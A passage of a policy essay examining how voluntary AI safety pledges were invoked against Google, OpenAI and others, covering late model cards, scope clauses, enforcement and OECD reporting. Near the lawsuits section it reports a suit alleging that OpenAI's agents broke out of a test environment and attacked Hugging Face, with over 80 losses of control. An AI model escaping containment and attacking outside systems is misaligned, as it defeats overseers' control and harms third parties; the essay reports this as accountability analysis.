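Six days later Fortune published the broadest version of the complaint. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) cited the White House commitments, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments together. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Washington think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that companies had made these promises "to the U.S. and the world". Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", which it had also told Fortune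 a week before. It did not answer when asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model.

The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a short section on safety tests. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston called it "meager". Google told them that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family".

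A 17-page document followed on 28 April. It gave results for specific tests and concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report came out in late June.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the part of the company that develops Gemini. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and mentions no other pledge. It asks Google to:

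- treat any publicly accessible model as deployed;
- publish a timetable for future safety reports;
- state for each release which governments and outside groups tested the model, and when.

News reports described the signatories as 60 UK parliamentarians. The list now has 63 names: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They include a former defence secretary, but they signed as individuals, and the letter did not commit any parliament or committee to anything.

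Google told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It acknowledged that it had given the institute access to the model only after releasing it.

### What did each text add?

Critics made four separate complaints, and the three texts support them to different degrees.

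| Complaint | White House commitments | G7 code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google published no report at launch | A report for each significant public release within scope; no deadline | A report for every significant release; no deadline | Public reporting in general terms; no deadline |
| The first card had little on safety | Lists what a report should contain, including results of adversarial testing | Has a similar list | Has no list |
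| Google would not say whether governments had tested the model | Companies disclose their red-teaming procedures | Companies give details of their evaluations | Companies explain how, "if at all", governments and others take part |
| The British institute got the model only after release | Red-teaming draws on independent experts | Independent outside testing, particularly before deployment | Risk assessment before deployment, considering outside results "as appropriate" |

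Critics drew their best argument about outside testers from the Seoul commitments. Paragraph VIII is the only clause in the three texts under which companies are specifically expected to explain the role of governments in assessing their models. Critics could therefore treat Google's silence itself as a possible breach. Nolan and Kahn suggested this in April, and the August letter relied on paragraph VIII more than any other.

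The Seoul commitments also gave British politicians a reason to get involved, because their government had co-sponsored them and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the wording gives Britain no special claim on Google. It has companies share confidential details with their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters, which for Google is the United States.

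PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the letter, says that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, but "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII. Even the second charge is open to dispute, because paragraph VIII does not require companies to give an explanation for each model or name their testers. Google could have argued that a general account of its practice was enough.

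The G7 code has a reporting scheme run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Google (2025) submitted its answers on 22 April, during the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro and six days after that model's first model card. On outside testing, Google gave the example of Gemini 1.5, an older model that external groups "including domain experts and a government body" had tested. Another question on the form was how companies' reports reflected "new significant releases". Critics wanted to know almost exactly this about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google answered by describing its annual reports on responsible AI, and said elsewhere in the form that it published model cards "regularly".

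During the dispute, an official form included a question to Google that was close to the point at issue, and Google's answer did not address the timing of model cards. This gave critics an opportunity, but the August letter did not mention the G7 code.

The letter also passed up useful wording in the White House and G7 texts. Because it relied on the Seoul promise to assess risks "before deploying" a model, it had to argue that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed even if the company calls it experimental. The White House text refers to "public releases" and the G7 code to "releases". Google could hardly deny that it had released a model to hundreds of millions of people, whatever it called the release. It could still have argued that the White House text did not cover this model, but its own claims about the model's benchmark scores made that difficult.

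PauseAI UK presumably chose the Seoul commitments because they suited its audience of British legislators, who had little standing to complain about a promise to a former American president. But having several texts helps critics less if the one that suits their audience lacks the better wording of another. Fortune could combine all three because a journalist doesn't need standing.

The extra texts gave critics no more support for the most obvious complaint, that a report came late, because none of the three sets a deadline. A company that publishes its report a month after releasing a new model can still say that it has published one. Most readers would assume that the report should appear with the model, and the drafters probably intended this.

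The number of texts also caused confusion. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records Viscount Colville of Culross telling the House of Lords on 21 July that Google had promised at the Bletchley summit to provide a "safety card" with each frontier model. Bletchley was the first AI summit, in 2023, but Google signed the commitments in Seoul the following year. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May.

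These mistakes did no obvious harm. In its published statements, Google said only that it was meeting all its commitments. It did not correct its critics or claim that a different text applied. The fear that a company would defend itself by citing whichever pledge it had kept did not come true here, perhaps because nobody with any authority pressed Google to be more specific.

### Did the pressure change anything?

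Google became somewhat more open, though it is hard to know how much of this was due to the pledges. The first card appeared before the production launch, earlier than Doshi had said it would. Criticism may have hurried it along. But PauseAI's timeline shows that Google changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview" on the same day, so the company may have planned to publish a card at that stage anyway.

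Google's August disclosures are better evidence. In April, the company had not answered questions about government testing. In its August reply to TIME about the letter, it named the UK AI Security Institute and three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said when the institute had received the model. Google had now disclosed most of what critics thought paragraph VIII required, but five months after the release. The reply also strengthened the case against Google, because it confirmed that the institute could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

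Google's practice may have improved after that. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written question from January 2026 that refers to Google DeepMind giving the institute access to Gemini 3 before its release. The minister declined to discuss which models the institute had tested, so the access is unconfirmed. If the question was accurate, Google gave the institute pre-release access that it had not given for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But by then Google had also signed the EU code, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect, so the letter is only one possible reason for the change.

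Google's reported reply did not address the letter's other two requests, for a timetable for future reports and a definition of deployment. These would have helped critics most next time, because each would have replaced a vague term with something an outsider could check.

No government appears to have ruled on the complaint. The clearest request for a ruling was a written question of 2 July 2025, which asked the British technology secretary for his assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a junior minister replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She welcomed Google's latest safety framework but did not say whether Google had stood by its agreement. Parallel Parliament shows that she had given the same answer a few days earlier, when asked whether the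 government would discuss the matter with Google.

Critics could have used the same tactic against the government. When the companies made their promises in Seoul, then prime minister Rishi Sunak said in a UK government press release that the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability. Peter Kyle, technology secretary during the dispute, had gone further before taking office. TIME notes that he said in the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. Neither statement seems to have put the government under much pressure to judge Google.

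Many of the critics had a different goal, which was regulation. PauseAI wrote in its background document that holding Google accountable would protect the legitimacy of the summits and "facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". Transformer, Bankston and Viscount Colville each used the missing report to argue for legislation. A broken promise supports that argument even if the company never puts it right, because it shows lawmakers that promises are not enough. Citing three pledges instead of one probably added little.

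### Did critics of other companies need several pledges?

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published the system card 22 days later, according to TIME. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was also 22 days late. Both companies had made the White House and Seoul commitments, so critics could cite much the same texts against both.

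OpenAI's delay got a few sentences in articles about Google, while Google faced months of criticism, questions in Parliament and an open letter. PauseAI also held a protest outside DeepMind's London office, its biggest so far, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because it was nearby.

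Some of the difference may reflect what the companies released and how they responded to questions. Deep Research was a single tool, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was arguably the most capable model in the world. OpenAI also gave Transformer some information about its safety testing when asked, while Google DeepMind had not replied by the time the newsletter was published. Even so, pressure seems to have depended more on whether an organised group was close enough to act than on how many pledges the company had signed.

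Critics of xAI had fewer pledges to cite, because the company had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and TIME wrote at the end of August that it had yet to publish any safety report for the model. TIME may have missed xAI's model card for Grok 4, which is dated 20 August, but either way the report was at least several weeks late. TIME could present the lack of a report as an apparent breach by citing only the Seoul commitments, and a White House signature would not obviously have made the case stronger.

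Critics had earlier used a single text to challenge companies. In July 2024, a year after the first companies made their promises at the White House, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed how well they were keeping them. The White House text lists the risk that a model might copy itself, or "self-replicate", among those companies should consider in testing. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test for this. Meta acknowledged that it had no specific test but said that it assessed whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

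A vaguer promise in the same document gave critics much less to work with than the specific clause that drew an explanation from Meta. The companies had agreed to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and Google, Microsoft and Meta all had reward schemes, but these excluded important problems, such as tricking a model into helping with misuse. Stein-Perlman thought the companies still arguably complied because the wording was so loose. Specific wording also seems to have made Seoul's paragraph VIII useful to critics, since it asked for something that earlier texts had not spelled out.

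### Can a court use a voluntary promise?

A court or regulator could impose consequences that an open letter can't. Consumer law generally forbids companies to mislead their customers, even through voluntary promises. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Google of several deceptive practices over Buzz, its social network, including falsely claiming to follow the privacy principles of the US–EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme. Google settled and accepted independent privacy audits for 20 years.

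An AI pledge could work the same way if a company kept telling the public that it was honouring the pledge when it wasn't. This would be hard to prove. Safe Harbor had fairly definite rules on matters such as notice and choice, but the White House commitments are vague, and a company accused of breaking them could defend itself with any reasonable reading of the text. A regulator would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers.

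Two lawsuits from November 2026 show what lawyers have preferred to rely on. In the first, California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims.

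The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases this charge on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. It does not mention the White House or Seoul commitments, although both cover security and testing. A lawyer has good reason to choose the company's own description of its safeguards, because it is much easier to disprove than a promise to "invest in" safeguards.

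The attorney general also has powers that critics of Google lacked. Those critics spent five months trying to find out who had tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the complaint, OpenAI resisted subpoenas and handed over little of value, but admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

On 12 November, four non-profit groups filed the other lawsuit, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, also under California's unfair competition law. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announces the case. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings about their own technology, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a roughly 25% chance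 that things will go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs are holding the companies to their own words, as in the accountability politics Keck and Sikkink described, but those words are predictions of danger rather than promises to prevent it.

The same complaint quotes Anthropic's statement, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that the insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Investors can sue over material falsehoods in such filings. If a company repeated a safety pledge in a filing while not keeping it, shareholders would have a stronger claim than anyone who had only the pledge.

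## Could companies choose the pledge, or the reading, that suited them?

Google's critics could quote whichever pledge had the most useful wording, and companies could be similarly selective. A company could refuse to sign a pledge (which can be forum shopping), sign it but keep only the convenient clauses (selective compliance), or argue that a particular model fell outside it. The last option has no standard name, but it may suit a company best because the company can still say it has kept its word.

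### Which pledges did companies sign?

Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed commitments in Washington, Seoul and Brussels. Companies looking for the most lenient forum would presumably have skipped at least one, so this is evidence against the simplest version of forum shopping. The White House and Seoul signatures are weak evidence, though, because signing placed almost no burden on the companies.

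The EU code is a better test because the AI Act gives it legal weight. Of the sixteen companies that first signed in Seoul, eight appear on the European Commission's list of full signatories, and xAI signed one chapter. The other seven are G42, Inflection, Meta, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Absence doesn't prove that a company was avoiding the code, since the Act's duties apply only to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Meta does offer them there, however, and publicly refused to sign.

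Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025, two weeks before those duties took effect. He said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The complaint about uncertainty is odd, because the Commission offers the code as a way to get more legal certainty. The complaint about scope is easier to understand, because a company that thinks the code demands more than the Act can try to satisfy the Act in its own way and skip the code's extra demands.

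xAI was more selective. It accepted the chapter on safety and security but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions overreach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. If xAI was looking for the cheapest chapter, this was a strange choice. The safety chapter is about managing severe risks, whereas much of the transparency chapter consists of a form for documenting a model. But the safety chapter also overlapped most with what xAI had already promised in Seoul, so signing it may have added little. The copyright chapter could have affected how the company gathers training data, which it had not promised to change.

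Google also objected to the copyright rules but signed the code in full, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, still worried that the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe, Kroet (2025) reports. Mistral signed too, although it was among the European companies that had asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The same article reports that OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in the region.

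The Commission promises signatories less paperwork, and they also get a seat on a taskforce, chaired by its AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign and that he welcomed direct contact with the AI Office (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*). Companies that stayed out could expect more inspections.

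Staying out also didn't release Meta from much. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their turnover, whether or not they signed (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, infers from these requests that the Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

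Meta therefore chose a different way of proving compliance rather than more lenient rules, which isn't quite forum shopping. Kaplan didn't cite the company's Seoul or White House commitments among his reasons. But Meta signed both of the pledges that nobody could enforce and refused the code, which had legal weight, as the pessimists would predict. Seven companies with similar commitments signed the code, probably because it gave them a safer way to meet duties they had anyway.

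Companies' choices about the G7 code are harder to trace because, as Wang and colleagues note, companies did not sign it as they signed some national commitments. Nolan nevertheless included among Google's pledges a voluntary code of conduct "signed in October 2023", presumably the G7 code. An outsider has to look through blog posts, company websites and the OECD's reporting forms to find out whether a company supports the code.

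A company could claim to support the code when that helps its image and then, if someone accuses it of a breach, point out that it never signed anything. Google did not use this defence in 2025, even though Fortune had cited the code against it.

### Which clauses did they keep?

A promise is easy to keep if the company would do the same thing anyway. In the White House text of July 2023, for example, companies agreed to support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, which a company selling AI to scientists and hospitals already does. A promise is harder to keep if it requires the company to spend money on something customers don't see, reveal something embarrassing or give up a sale. A programme to detect insiders who might steal a model requires that kind of spending, and publishing the results of adversarial tests can embarrass the company.

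Many promises have an easier part and a harder part. The promise to report publicly on models, for example, covered both what a model can do and how it performed in safety evaluations. By the end of 2024 all sixteen White House signatories had published something about capabilities, but only five had published safety evaluations, according to Wang and colleagues' scores. A company that publishes only capabilities can still say truthfully that it reports on its models. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nolan reports, and safety researchers criticised it too.

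Companies have even more room under the Seoul commitments. In AGORA's copy, the phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in eight numbered paragraphs, including where companies agree to consider outside evaluations and to consult their home governments about risk thresholds. Companies may also let their approaches "evolve", as long as they explain the changes publicly.

A company that weakens its safety framework can argue that it is still following the Seoul commitments. That argument would be harder to make if the company abandoned its promise to hold back a dangerous model, because that promise is explicit. But each company sets its own threshold for what counts as too dangerous, so it could raise the threshold instead.

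Overlap also lets a company cite its record on one pledge as proof that it has met another, which is often legitimate. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that matches all its commitments with what it has done. There it counts the same work towards the White House, G7 and Seoul texts where all three call for risk assessment. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for other companies, but add that it doesn't show whether Anthropic has done enough to meet the White House's standard or their own.

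The method is less reliable when two promises look alike but differ in detail. In Seoul, companies committed to red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". The White House commitment also covers societal risks such as bias and discrimination. A company that tested a model only for help with weapons and cyberattacks could list those tests under both pledges, although it would have kept only the Seoul promise. Readers would notice only if they compared the original texts.

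The clearest examples of companies giving themselves too much credit involve only one pledge, the White House commitments. Eight of the sixteen signatories discussed publicly how they were keeping their commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of their claims. Meta said that it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but that material had already counted towards its promise on public reporting. Salesforce took credit for rewarding people who find security flaws, but didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

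In July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published a similar comparison describing how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the EU code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Such comparisons are more trustworthy when a regulator can demand the documents behind them, but nobody can demand the documents behind a company's account of how it has kept its Seoul commitments.

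### When does a model fall outside the promise?

Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a company can withdraw from a promise it no longer likes. In early 2025, Google withdrew its own pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. But withdrawing attracts more attention than keeping the promise and saying that it doesn't cover a particular model.

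Companies could choose the pledge that suited them because the scope clauses set different benchmarks. The July 2023 commitments cover a new model only if it beats the industry frontier. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers a model that beats the company's own best, and the Seoul commitments cover one that matches the most advanced models.

The July text leaves open whether the frontier moves as companies release better models, but early readers took "frontier" to mean the models of July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), describes the commitments as applying only to the next generation of models. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, warned that they would exclude any system no more capable than GPT-4. Neither had much reason at the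 time to ask whether the frontier would move.

Suppose everyone agreed on a single scale of ability, on which the best model of July 2023 scores 40. A company's best model now scores 60, and a rival's model, the best in the industry, scores 80. The company then releases a new model. The table shows which wordings cover it, depending on its score.

| New model's score | July text, compared with July 2023 (above 40) | July text, compared with the day of release (above 80) | September text (above 60) | Seoul text (80 or above) |
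|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 70 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 80 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 85 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The widest disagreement is between the two readings of the July text, which lead to different results for every model except the one that outperforms the whole industry. Even a company that had signed only that text would have had considerable freedom to choose the reading that suited it.

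What each wording covers also depends on the company's position in the industry. For a company well behind the leaders, the September wording covers every new model that is the company's best so far, while the Seoul wording may cover none of them. A leading company can release a cheaper, slightly weaker model that no version covers except the July text with its benchmark fixed in 2023.

### Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

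OpenAI made an argument of this kind when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". According to Nolan, OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI's argument meant that it never had to publish a report, whereas Google's defence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental only postponed one.

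The comparison with o3 and o4-mini has a timing problem because neither model was available when OpenAI released GPT-4.1. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) is dated 16 April, two days after that release. But OpenAI could have made much the same argument with its older reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
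|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.2% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI called "a leading model for coding", was the best of the four at fixing software and the worst at science. The White House text refers to models that are "overall more powerful" but gives no method for combining such results. OpenAI could reasonably judge GPT-4.1 weaker than o1 overall. A critic could reasonably reply that coding mattered most, because a model that is good at fixing software may also be good at finding flaws to exploit, and the White House text lists cyber capabilities among the risks companies should test for.

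GPT-4.5 is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's argument. OpenAI (2025) published its system card in February, although o1 beat it on all four tests in the table. If a model needs no report when a reasoning model outperforms it, GPT-4.5 didn't need one either. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI told developers that GPT-4.1 would replace GPT-4.5, with "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities". Developers who switched moved from a model with a safety report to one without. OpenAI could answer that GPT-4.5 deserved more scrutiny because it was the company's largest model yet, but size isn't the test in the White House or Seoul commitments.

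Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on which pledge applies and what "frontier" means. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July version of the White House text, so the company accepted that wording. If the frontier means the models of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was well past it, because it beat even GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, "across the board". If it means the best models of April 2025, GPT-4.1 was probably behind it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available. The September and Seoul wordings would probably exclude GPT-4.1 too. The G7 code would help critics more because it calls for reports on all significant releases, but they would first have to show that OpenAI had endorsed it.

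OpenAI could have made the same argument if it had signed only in Washington or only in Seoul. As quoted by Nolan, the company used the word "frontier" without specifying whose definition it meant. Signing both pledges didn't rule the argument out, because both texts let the company decide which models are at the frontier.

Improvements can also reach the public without a new model. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 only to developers, but said it had gradually added many of the same improvements to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The White House promise on reporting applies to new and significant public releases. Neither that text nor the Seoul commitments has a rule for when an updated model counts as a new one.

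### Are differences in scope always a problem?

The scope clauses may differ for honest reasons. The companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 included Adobe, Salesforce and Stability AI, which were unlikely to build a model that outperformed the whole industry. The July wording would have left them with hardly any promises about particular models. Comparing each company's new model with its previous best made more of those promises apply to them. The July wording also made sense for the leading developers, because testing takes time and money, and a model no more capable than those already on the market adds less new danger.

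The September text openly adjusts the promises to the company, stating that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" depending on their roles. Companies in the July group agreed to pay significant attention to every risk on the White House's list, but those in the September group had to do so only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a company that makes image generators, which has little reason to test whether they can copy themselves. It also means the September text covers more models but leaves each company to decide what to test them for.

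Wang and colleagues think the White House should have tailored the commitments more to each company. For example, it asked companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights. They prefer the approach of the separate 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms. Such tailoring leaves companies less choice, because everyone can see in advance which duties each company has.

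Vagueness within a text probably helps companies more than differences between texts do. Cohere and IBM signed the September version of the White House commitments and then signed the Seoul commitments. If one of them releases a model that only the White House text covers, it can truthfully say that the Seoul commitments don't apply, but a critic can rebut that defence by citing the White House text. OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is harder to rebut, because even a critic who knows every text can't prove that the model was at the frontier.

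## Was anyone responsible for checking?

The White House or the British government could have settled whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model by telling OpenAI how it interpreted the pledge it had sponsored. OpenAI would then have had to publish a safety report or disagree in public. Neither government appears to have given OpenAI its interpretation. When governments announced the first four pledges, they gave nobody the job of checking them, and each sponsor could hope that another would do it.

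### Why might several monitors do worse than one?

Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening.

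Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, turned the idea into a game. Suppose *n* governments could each challenge a company that has broken a promise. If at least one does, the company corrects its conduct and every government gains *b*. Each government that makes the challenge loses *c* in staff time and goodwill, and *c* is smaller than *b*. They all decide without knowing what the others will do.

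A government on its own will always act, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero. When there are two or more, each would rather another acted. If they are all in the same position and haven't agreed who should act, the natural prediction is that each stays quiet with the same probability, *q*. This is stable only if acting and staying quiet are worth the same, since otherwise every government would pick the better option.

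Acting is worth *b* − *c*. Staying quiet is worth *b* if any of the other *n* − 1 governments acts, and the chance of that is 1 − *q*^(*n*−1). Setting the two equal gives:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The chance that all *n* stay quiet is *q*^*n*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table shows the results when the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit (*c*/*b* = 0.25).

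| Number of governments | Chance that any one stays quiet | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |

As the number of governments grows, the chance that none of them acts approaches 25%. The governments also don't benefit from each other's presence, since each gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as it would get by doing the job alone.

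*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) showed that when volunteers come forward anonymously, having more players makes it more likely that nobody acts, even if only one volunteer has to do the work. A central office that merely asked for volunteers could therefore keep two governments from duplicating each other's complaints, but it would not solve the problem.

The model probably overstates the danger. If five listeners in the seizure experiment each had a 31% chance of going for help, the chance that none of them went would be about 16%, compared with 15% for a lone listener. The victim would be hardly worse off with five listeners, even though each was much less likely to help. Later experiments with Diekmann's game also found that people volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts.

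Governments also differ in ways the model leaves out. One that isn't trying to attract AI investment has less to lose from a quarrel with Google than one that is, so it might act. Governments can also wait a month and complain if nobody else has. If they agree in advance that one of them will take the lead, the problem disappears however many governments there are.

The diffusion explanation makes a more basic assumption, that every government wants the promise kept badly enough to act alone if it had to. If each government would lose more than it gained by acting, none would act, even as the only sponsor. That lack of incentive explains at least part of the record better than diffusion does, because the White House text already lacked a monitor in July 2023, when it was the only one of the five pledges that existed.

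### Who looked after the White House promises?

Defenders of overlap expect another sponsor to step in when one loses interest. The White House commitments tested this expectation in January 2025, when the administration that brokered them left office.

By early March, Anthropic had removed several of the commitments from its website. They included promises to share information about managing AI risks with governments and other companies, and to research bias and discrimination, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour its commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

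If Clark meant it, Anthropic's obligations had not changed. In any case, a company can't end a public promise by deleting a web page. A watchdog had raised the question and Clark's answer went to the press, but the incident was also a good opportunity for the other sponsors to check. Anthropic had made the same promises to the British and South Korean governments in Seoul, and either could have sent a short letter asking for confirmation. Neither appears to have done so. They may have thought Clark's answer was enough, or seen the matter as one for Washington.

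Canada was even less likely to be the backup, because Anthropic never signed its code. The code also does not appear to make anyone responsible for collecting audit results.

### Did the next summits follow up?

The Seoul commitments, unlike the White House text, came with a date for everyone to meet again. A month before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) argued that these regular meetings kept governments and companies accountable. Its example was the safety frameworks, which companies had agreed in Seoul to present in Paris.

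There is no public sign that the Paris summit formally reviewed what the companies presented. Most participating governments signed a statement that only took note of the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. Neither the United States nor Britain, which had co-sponsored the Seoul commitments, signed it. France had also widened the agenda to subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture, so safety promises got a smaller share of the attention.

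A civil-society group scored the companies instead, in a tracker released after the deadline. It rated six companies as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The total of ten companies with full or partial credit is consistent with the count of ten published frameworks.

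Companies rushed to publish in the days before the Paris summit even though no official was going to review what they published. A formal review would have mattered most for the companies that missed the deadline.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made new commitments about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. These were reasonable goals, but they did not address the frameworks that were already a year late.

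It seems more likely that checking lapsed at each change of host than that several governments were waiting for each other to do it. The host sets the agenda, and a new host gets more credit for announcing its own commitments than for auditing someone else's.

### The G7 code found a monitor

Of the four purely voluntary pledges, the G7's Hiroshima code came closest to having a designated lead. In 2024 G7 members called on the OECD to develop "appropriate mechanisms to monitor the voluntary application" of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). This is the best counterexample to the claim that more sponsors meant less follow-up.

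The scheme opened in February 2025. An organisation answers 39 questions about how it identifies risks, secures its systems, reports on them and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's list shows 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026, up to late November. Sixteen of the organisations that reported in 2026 had also reported in 2025, and the other nineteen were new.

Many of the organizations that report under the HAIP framework have little to do with frontier models. They include the company that runs the Paris metro and, in both years, a South Korean preparatory school. The school's first report was 14 pages long, four more than Anthropic's (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, annex). Participation looks lower among the sixteen companies that made commitments at the White House.

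| Reports to the OECD | White House signatories |
|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| 2025 only | Amazon |
| 2026 only | Cohere |
| Neither year | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |

In Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House promises, the seven companies that reported had averaged 68% and the nine that didn't, 42%. So the scheme mostly gathered more information from companies that already published a lot. Inflection endorsed the G7 code in a blog post but never reported on it. Meta never filled in the questionnaire, though it was one of seventeen organisations on the task force that designed it. According to Bogen and colleagues, fewer than half of the seventeen reported in the first year.

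Some organisations have also been slow to keep their promises to report. In May 2026, the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire and listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it. It asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next review (OECD, 2026). By late November, only about 20 of these organisations had a 2026 report listed. Amazon and Mistral were among those that did not. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so none of them has strictly broken its pledge.

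### What did the reports contain?

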